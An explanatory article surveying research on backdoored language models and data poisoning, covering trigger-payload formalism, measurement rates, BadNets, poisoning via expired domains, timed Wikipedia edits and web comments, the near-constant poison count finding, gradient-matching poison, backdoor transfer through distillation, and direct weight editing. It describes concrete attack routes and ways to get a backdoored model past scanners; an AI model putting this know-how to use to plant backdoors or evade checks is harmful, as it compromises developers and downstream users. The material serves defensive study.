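# Backdoored AI models: how training by an adversary changes the risk of trigger-based behaviour

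## What a backdoored model is

A backdoored model is an AI model that works normally until its input meets a condition that an adversary chose in advance, then does what the adversary trained it to do. The adversary might be the company that trained the model, a stranger who altered a copy of it, or someone who slipped text into its training data. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a hidden way into a program. A neural network's backdoor is stored in the millions or billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so there is no suspicious line of code to find.

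### How a language model is made

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which Microsoft describes as "large tables of numbers" in a February 2026 account of its research on backdoors.

Developers set those numbers, the model's weights, in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make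 the model helpful and harmless, using examples, rewards or practice on attacks. The developer then saves the weights as a checkpoint, a file that anyone who has it can copy, share and train further.

Adversaries can interfere with this process in more than one way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an adversary can plant text on web pages that later enter a training set. It also notes that the high cost of training leads people to reuse each other's checkpoints, so one compromised model can reach many users downstream. A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the file, but malware scanners exist for that. These scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it changes only the numbers in the file's existing tables.

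### Trigger, payload and the rule that joins them

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Someone fine-tunes a model to answer questions about capital cities, including questions in which the user guesses wrong. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. An adversary alters a fraction of the training examples so that each opens with a short, odd phrase and its answer agrees with the user's guess. After training, the model still corrects wrong guesses unless the phrase is present, in which case it confirms that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with whatever the user suggested is the payload.

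Bullwinkel and colleagues write the general rule as a conditional formula:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ a possible response, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the weights. The formula uses distributions because a language model has many possible responses to any prompt, each with its own probability. The model's responses follow the baseline distribution $p_b$ when the trigger is absent and the target distribution $p_t$ when it is present. If the payload is one fixed sentence, $p_t$ puts nearly all its probability on that sentence, and the rest of the prompt hardly affects the response. If the payload is code with security holes, $p_t$ spreads over many different programs and still depends on what the user asked for.

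The condition "if $T \in x$" is an approximation, at least for backdoors planted by simple fine-tuning, because part of the trigger can sometimes set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed backdoored models random fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Larger models varied in how much of the trigger they needed.

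Researchers use the term "sleeper agent" for a language model with a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears, and "clean model" for one in which no adversary has planted anything. The backdoor stays in the model's weights from one conversation to the next, whereas in prompt injection the attacker's instruction arrives with the input.

### Measuring a backdoor with two rates

Suppose a researcher has planted a backdoor and so knows the trigger. She gives the model 100 prompts that contain the trigger and 100 ordinary prompts that do not. The payload appears in 96 responses from the first group and in 1 from the second. The attack success rate is 96 per cent and the false trigger rate is 1 per cent:

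$$
\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that yield the payload}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}
$$

$$
\text{false trigger rate} = \frac{\text{ordinary inputs that yield the payload}}{\text{all ordinary inputs}}
$$

Neither number means much alone. A model that produced the payload on every prompt would have a perfect attack success rate, but it would be broken rather than backdoored. The researcher should also run the triggered prompts through a clean model. If the payload is something mild, such as agreeing with the user, a clean model might produce it on 40 of the 100 prompts, and the backdoor would then account only for the increase from 40 to 96.

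Many papers report clean accuracy beside the attack success rate. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The clean accuracy of Khilar's models stayed at about 0.88 after backdooring, while attack success was near 1.00. Clean accuracy differs from the false trigger rate, because clumsy training can make a model worse at its ordinary task without making it produce the payload when the trigger is absent.

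The false trigger rate also goes by several names. *MEGen* (2024) reports a "false triggered rate" of at most 1.4 per cent across five datasets, and under 0.5 per cent in most cases. The "accidental trigger rate" in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) is an average of toxicity probabilities from an automatic classifier, so it should not be compared with a count of responses. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), the attacker spreads a trigger over several turns of a conversation. Conversations that contained only half of the trigger falsely set off the payload less than 10 per cent of the time in Mistral-7B, one of the two models tested.

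A small test can miss false triggers that would be common in deployment. A model that falsely triggers on 3 per cent of ordinary prompts has about a one in twenty chance of showing no false triggers in a test of 100. Even a rate of 0.3 per cent would produce 3,000 stray payloads a day in a service that handled a million prompts daily. An adversary who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore has a strong reason to lower this rate.

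### From intrusion detectors to a marked stop sign

Concern about adversaries in the training process predates modern language models. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what an adversary who "mis-trains" an intrusion detector could do. The detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest as possible intrusions. They distinguished "causative" attacks, which influence the training data, from "exploratory" attacks, which only probe the learner for information about it.

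Barreno and colleagues work through the case of a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the traffic it has accepted, treats everything inside the sphere as normal, and retrains on whatever it accepts. An adversary who wants one particular hostile packet to pass sends points that lie just on the edge of the sphere, on the side facing that packet. The detector accepts them, which shifts the average, and the sphere moves with it until the packet falls inside. They proved that even with full control of the incoming data and unlimited rounds of retraining, the adversary needs at least $e^{D-1}$ points, where $D$ is the distance the sphere must travel, measured in radii. Moving the sphere five radii takes at least 55 points.

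After such an attack, the packet gets through no matter who sends it. Unlike this attack, a backdoor uses a mark that the adversary can add to many different inputs and that changes the output wherever it appears.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built backdoored image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, calls BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack. This is open to dispute, since *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with a hidden trojan in a neural network in 2013. Later work adopted the threat as BadNets described it. A user cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps back some labelled pictures and accepts the network only if it scores well enough on them. A malicious trainer tries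 to return a network that passes this check but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property. Gu and colleagues expressed the property as a function $P(x)$ that equals 1 if the input has it and 0 otherwise. This is broader than $T \in x$, because $P$ can test for anything about the input, including properties that a search for a fixed string would miss.

Intuitively, a backdoored network should be possible because its behaviour could be built from three parts: one network that does the ordinary task, a second that only recognises the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the first whenever the second detects the trigger. The user has fixed the architecture in advance, so the trainer cannot add the extra parts, but training on altered examples can find weights that make a single network do both jobs.

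Their main test used photographs of US road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. A network trained without a backdoor classified 90.0 per cent of unmarked signs correctly. A network backdoored with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, classified 89.3 per cent of unmarked signs correctly and labelled 90.3 per cent of marked stop signs as speed limits. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, the figures were 90.2 and 93.7 per cent. With a picture of a bomb, they were 87.1 and 94.2 per cent, and a careful user might have noticed the lower accuracy on unmarked signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

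The user's check fails because none of the pictures she kept back has a sticker on it. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the sticker was present, roughly matching the second network they had imagined. Those neurons survived when the team retrained the later layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9 per cent on unmarked Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on marked ones, while the sticker lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only about 2.5 points. The 25 per cent drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack that amplified the trigger neurons and lost some accuracy on unmarked signs.

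### What a payload can do once a model writes and acts

An image classifier can only return a label, so its payload can only be a wrong label. The first backdoors in text models also had wrong labels as their payload. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), attackers chose words or phrases that made a text classifier return the label they wanted. Models that generate free text allow a much wider range of payloads. The paper's examples include compliance with any harmful request that contains the trigger, slanted sentiment in the model's writing, and exploitable code. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describe the same expansion.

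When a model can use tools, the payload can be an action as well as text. An agent is a language model that can operate software, such as a search tool or a company database, and a backdoored agent can do damage that doesn't show in its answers. The agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) leak private data when the trigger appears. The attack succeeded on more than 94 per cent of triggered queries in every configuration. On 5,000 ordinary queries, single-word triggers fired by accident about 1 per cent of the time, and triggers of two or more words did so 0.3 per cent of the time or less.

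The wider range of payloads makes the attack success rate harder to interpret. It is easy to check whether a classifier labelled a stop sign as a speed limit, but someone has to decide which free-text responses count as the payload. When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts any response that is not a refusal as a success, so a useless or garbled answer would count.

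### Poisoning without a trigger

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into a model's training data to change what it learns. It is one way to create a backdoor, but an adversary who holds the weights can also alter them directly. Poisoning often involves no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters in which the adversary fills spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages starts to block legitimate mail for everyone. In the notation of BadNets, $P(x) = 1$ for every input, so the model has no normal behaviour that could conceal the attack.

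Broad poisoning is much easier to notice than a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues observe that attacks which degrade a whole model usually show up in its standard performance metrics. Gu and colleagues note that a validation set would have exposed an earlier attack on shared training, in which an adversary who poisoned 10 per cent of the data got one class misclassified 99 per cent of the time. Narrow poisoning can stay hidden even without a trigger, as when the adversary changes the prediction for only a handful of chosen inputs.

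A backdoored model is harder to distinguish from a biased one when its trigger is a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* examines backdoors that respond to a subject the attacker chooses. If ordinary users raise that subject every day, they will activate the backdoor without any help from the attacker, and to them the model will seem biased. The NIST glossary requires a trigger to be rare in normal operation, which is a sensible criterion, though rarity is a matter of degree.

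### Two meanings of "adversarially trained"

In most of the machine-learning literature, adversarial training is a defence. The developer generates inputs designed to fool the model, trains the model on them with the correct labels, and repeats this until such inputs no longer fool it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is among the few defences against these inputs that have held up, though it requires a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

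A backdoored model is "adversarially trained" in the sense that an adversary trained it, but the term usually refers to a defence. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues used the clearer term "maliciously trained". The two procedures can look similar because both add specially made examples to the training set, but the defender labels those examples correctly, while the attacker in BadNets labelled them incorrectly. Both meanings apply to the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues backdoored models and then used adversarial training on them as a defence.

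## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

An adversary can plant a backdoor without ever accessing the model by getting poisoned examples into the developer's training set. These examples may make up a tiny fraction of the data. So few can be enough because of the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### Why training produces a conditional rule

A language model's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the response in that example. A response with probability 1 has a loss of 0, and a response with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole training set. If poisoned examples make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set, the average splits into two parts, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write as a weighted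 sum:

$$
L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)
$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean examples and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on the poisoned ones. The developer wants to reduce only $L_{\text{clean}}$, but she doesn't know that some examples are poisoned, so she reduces the sum.

Take an invented fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. In 100 of them the prompt contains a trigger and the response is a fixed payload, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Suppose that a clean model has a loss of 2.00 on the clean examples and gives the payload a probability of one in a million. Training could move that model in several directions:

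| What the model does | Clean loss | Poisoned loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns the payload | 2.00 | 13.82 | 2.118 |
| Gives the payload a 99% chance on every prompt | 6.61 | 0.01 | 6.539 |
| Gives the payload a 1% chance on every prompt | 2.01 | 4.61 | 2.036 |
| Gives the payload a 99% chance if the trigger is present, and otherwise behaves as before | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.980 |

The poisoned examples are 1 per cent of the training set but account for 6.5 per cent of the loss of a model that ignores them, so learning them can lower the total loss. Always producing the payload would greatly increase the loss on clean examples. Producing it occasionally, regardless of the input, would lower the total slightly. Producing it only when the trigger is present gives the lowest total, because this removes nearly all of the poisoned loss and adds nothing to the clean loss. The developer's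 ordinary tests measure only the clean loss, which is 2.00 with or without the backdoor.

Halder and colleagues prove that, for small amounts of poison in general, poison at rate $\varepsilon$ shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but raises the clean loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poison would quarter the damage. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. Their pre-training runs did not follow this law exactly. The damage grew as a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$, and that power changed with model size and training time. Because those runs measured general loss of quality and used more poison than backdoor attacks do, they provide little evidence of how much a backdoor harms ordinary performance.

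The table also assumes that the trigger never turns up in a clean example. Where it does, the clean example pulls the other way, and the lowest loss comes from giving the payload a probability equal to its share of all examples that contain the trigger:

$$
p(\text{payload} \mid T) = \frac{n_{\text{poison}}}{n_{\text{poison}} + n_{\text{clean with } T}}
$$

If one clean example in a thousand contains the trigger, the invented set of about 10,000 clean examples has about 10 with the trigger, alongside 100 poisoned ones, and the payload's probability after the trigger is 91 per cent. With a million clean examples, about 1,000 would contain the trigger, and the probability would drop to 9 per cent. But if the trigger never appears in ordinary text, every example containing it is poisoned, no matter how much clean data the developer adds. This suggests that an attacker with a rare trigger needs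 a certain number of poisoned examples, not a certain share of the data. It does not prove it, because real training takes a limited number of small steps and a model can forget what it learned early on.

### Where an outsider's data can enter

Pre-training data is the most exposed, since so much of it comes from web pages that strangers control. Publishers of large datasets often release only a list of web addresses, because copying the content would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each user then downloads the content, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put anything at the listed address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

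In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains behind ten image datasets and priced the expired ones that were for sale. A buyer could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset, for $1,000. Controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, would have cost $60. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks often need only 0.01 per cent of the data, but the attack they cite assumed control of the captions as well as the images, and a domain buyer controls only the images.

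Wikipedia, a common source of training text, can also be poisoned, through well-timed edits. Developers usually train on one of its periodic snapshots. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. An edit made just before then costs nothing and stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that such edits could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all the datasets they studied,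 and said in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and fewer people can add to them. Developers collect some of this data from public sources and outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could get hired as a contractor, though researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web. They cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and others in which 100 poisoned samples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* examines attacks triggered by a topic, in which the poisoned examples pair ordinary questions about a politician or company with slanted answers. A reviewer who reads one of these pairs on its own might see only a poor answer. According to the same paper, most earlier studies poisoned 5 per cent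 of the set or less, assuming that an outsider who poisoned more would attract attention.

An adversary can also plant a backdoor through human preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack that poisons the reward model's training data. An annotator who prefers the harmful response whenever the prompt contains a trigger teaches the reward model to score harmful responses higher when the trigger is present. If this rule carries over, the language model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. The annotator affects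 the language model only through the reward model, so the attack can succeed on the reward model and still fail on the language model.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

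Souly and colleagues tested this by pre-training 72 models from scratch. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

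Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then randomly chosen tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless on certain inputs. The team chose it mainly because they could measure its effect during pre-training, before a model can follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

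With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives the following shares:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
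| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. It also appeared after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, a pattern that was clearest in the runs with 500. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. The loss argument is another reason to expect this result, because text without the trigger does little to counteract the rule, so adding more of it should weaken the poison's effect only slightly.

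Full pre-training runs are expensive, so the team varied other conditions by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Poison made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when the team packed more of them into each batch, the group of examples that the training algorithm processes together before each adjustment of the weights. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor, so 50 poisoned samples in one batch would teach it less than 50 spread over many.

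In another Pythia test, the team used batches that contained only poisoned samples, and the attack succeeded after about four of them, whether they came a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway or near the end. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. The experiments therefore support the claim that the number needed stays roughly constant as models grow, but that number is not always 250, because it depends on the payload and on how the poison is spread through the data.

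In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor also became more specific to its trigger. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger. With more clean training, it soon stopped, while its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. It never began switching language on ordinary text. On eight standard tests, the backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original, as the loss argument predicts.

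In their last set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, which showed the model complying with a harmful request that contained the trigger, they included an example of it refusing a harmful request without the trigger, so the trigger was the main difference between the two groups. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In all of these runs they shuffled the poisoned examples in among the rest, and the conclusion is firmest for that arrangement.

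### How far the result extends

Gibberish is about the easiest payload a model could learn, because the same breakdown in output works after any prompt. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues add that it is unknown whether more complex payloads need more data. Their pre-training backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning.

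In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much more harmful payload, in which the trigger was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

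When the trigger occurred naturally in the victim's own requests, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. An average rate of only 8 per cent per attempt could produce that figure, so it is less alarming than it looks beside the attack success rates given earlier. Hu and colleagues counted this way because, they argue, a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Without any trigger, the agents produced the payload in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

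The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some were sample conversations in which the payload followed the trigger, and others were ordinary prose that stated the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. With the natural trigger, the conversations gave a success rate of 3.2 per cent in the largest model and the prose gave 92.7 per cent, so a count of poisoned documents means little without a description of their contents. Hu and colleagues suspect that the rates differ because later training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it overwrites a belief.

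Hu and colleagues also tested a much smaller dose on the largest model. They used 2,500 prose documents with the rare string as trigger, about 500,000 tokens in total, which is slightly more than in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The payload appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for the same trigger at the full dose. This was a single run, and another run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8 per cent, so the exact figures are mostly noise. Still, a similar number of poisoned tokens produced gibberish reliably but this payload only rarely. Part of the gap may come from later training, which the gibberish models had not gone through when they were tested.

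The models in these studies are also small by the standards of 2026, and 260 billion tokens is a fraction of the trillions that developers now use. The limited evidence on size suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor. With the natural trigger and the prose documents, the success rate in the agent experiments rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. All three sizes saw the same amount of clean text, however, so the experiments don't show whether more clean text would dilute the poison. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers planted triggers in the pre-training data to make the output switch language. The triggers worked over 89 per cent of the time in the model with 1.5 billion weights and over 98 per cent of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion. This is evidence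 that a bigger model learns such rules well, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could have got the documents into the training data, because the developers planted the triggers themselves.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most developers of open datasets draw on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and put these through the software that developers use to prepare training data. The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then got through the filters. Multiplying the three gives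 the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that many feasible with automated posting. They also tested advertisements, which failed because the ad text never reached the extracted page.

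The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. It assumes she can post on every page with a comment section, though some sites require an account. The poisoned comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total number of poisoned tokens matters as well as the number of documents, she would need about 8,400 comments in the training data and would have to try to post on more than six million pages. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but kept to one typical length, so their results don't show which matters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this destroys gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but preserves about two thirds of false claims written in natural prose.

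### Poison that does not contain the payload

In all of these attacks, the payload appears somewhere in the poisoned text, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models to connect a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appeared in the training data. They did this by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens.

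The method relies on the way training changes a model. Every piece of training text pushes the weights in some direction, called its gradient. Training on the secret prompt $x^{(s)}$ followed by the secret response $y^{(s)}$ would push them in one particular direction. With a model of her own, the attacker can compute that direction and then search for a different text $x^{(p)}$ that pushes the weights in nearly the same one. The search maximises the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

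$$
\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}),\ \nabla_\theta L(x^{(p)})\big)
$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical. Training on enough such texts moves a model's weights towards those it would have had if it had trained on the secret pair itself. In terms of the weighted loss, lowering $L_{\text{poison}}$ on one set of texts also lowers the loss on another set that the developer never had.

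Bouaziz and colleagues intended their method to protect dataset owners. An owner could add such texts to a dataset before publishing it, then query a company's model with the secret prompt to find out whether the company had trained on the data. Because of this purpose, the researchers measured success by checking whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most probable next tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 49,000. A clean model would pass this check for a given token about 0.04 per cent of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion weights and four secrets of five tokens each, the chance that a clean model would do as well by luck was below $10^{-55}$.

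That is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something, but it is a weaker result than an attack success rate, because a token can be among the 20 most probable and still hardly ever appear in the output. The secrets were random strings of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant a harmful instruction this way. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and the attacker needed to know which tokeniser the developer used to split text into tokens. Putting the secret pair directly into the training data worked better than this method.

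The poisoned texts looked like nonsense, and a standard quality classifier marked every one as low quality, so ordinary data filtering would have removed them. But searching the data for a suspected payload would have found nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues also expect that further work could make the texts harder to spot.

### Backdoors passed from one model to another

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. If the teacher has a backdoor, its outputs could poison the student's training data, even though the student's developer never handled the data that planted the backdoor in the teacher.

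An ordinary backdoor usually doesn't pass from a teacher model to a student trained only on the teacher's written responses. A typical trigger is rare, which keeps the backdoor hidden from the teacher's users. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) explains that this rarity also keeps the trigger out of nearly all the prompts the developer uses for distillation, so the teacher behaves normally on them and the student has little or no chance to see the payload.

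An attacker who expects a model to be distilled can design a backdoor trigger that survives the process. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* describes a trigger made of several words that are each common but rarely occur together. Ordinary prompts then contain parts of the trigger often enough to pass on a signal, while the full combination stays rare. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested this design with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests or answer in French. Backdoors passed to student models even though the distillation prompts were clean. Transfer was strongest when the attacker had correctly guessed which dataset the developer would use, but the harmful-request backdoor also transferred in almost all other cases.

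A backdoor can sometimes spread from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a backdoored teacher model answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The student started from the same base model and trained only on the teacher's continuations of number sequences. 90,000 sequences were enough to transfer the backdoor when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. When it saw only the numbers the teacher produced, it first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The backdoor seems to alter the teacher's probabilities very slightly even where the trigger is absent, and most of that information is lost when the teacher outputs a single token. Earlier work had found that this kind of transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, which limits it mostly to developers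 who distil within one family of models.

Some backdoors that a student model seems to inherit from its teacher actually come from poisoned training data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with a backdoor that made them give a fixed refusal. Of the prompts used for distillation, 5 per cent contained the trigger. They also trained a second group of students on the same prompts without a teacher. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone, and only the smallest Qwen student needed the teacher. The data also determined where in the prompt the trigger worked. Students distilled from the Gemma teachers responded to it only at the end, although the teachers responded to it anywhere.

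## Backdoors planted by someone who controls the weights

An adversary who controls a model's weights can train the model or edit the weights directly, then pass on the altered checkpoint, without having to hide malicious examples from anyone. The malicious trainer in BadNets had this control.

Today the most obvious candidate for planting such a backdoor is the publisher of a modified checkpoint. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, points out that people who run open models often download a copy that a stranger has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. It cites a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

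An employee with write access can plant a backdoor in a model after training and before customers use it. An intruder can replace the stored model file with a backdoored one. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible entry points. The model's developer could also plant the backdoor, in which case there may be no clean original to compare the model with.

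### What control of the weights adds

A data poisoner contributes some of the training examples but doesn't choose the rest of the data or the training method. She usually can't examine the model until its developer releases it. By then, later training may have removed her backdoor, as happened to the pre-training backdoors of Souly and colleagues.

Someone who controls the weights makes all of these choices. She can use as much poisoned data as she likes, because nobody else inspects it, and she can change the loss, for example by adding a penalty when the model departs from the original model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. She can also combine training methods. Zeng and colleagues describe two attacks on agents, Sleeper Cell and Kerkoporta, that used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train in harmful actions hidden behind normal behaviour.

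Her biggest advantage is that she can test the result before anyone else sees it. Suppose that a scanner catches 90 per cent of the backdoored models she makes, and that each attempt passes or fails independently of the others. A data poisoner with one attempt gets through 10 per cent of the time. An adversary with her own copy of the scanner needs ten attempts on average:

$$
\frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10
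$$

The attacker discards the versions that the scanner catches and publishes one that passes. Her attempts are not independent, because a scanner that detects something essential to her method would catch every version. But she would find that out in private and could switch to another method. She can do the same with benchmarks and safety tests, most of which are public.

### Lazarus: rewriting a handful of neurons

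An adversary who holds the weights may not need to train the model. In Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus method, the adversary rewrites fewer than ten of its neurons. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number from its inputs. Some of its weights determine when it becomes active, and others determine what it contributes to the model's prediction. Dormant neurons contribute so little on ordinary inputs that switching them off barely changes the predictions, so an adversary can repurpose them without damaging the model much.

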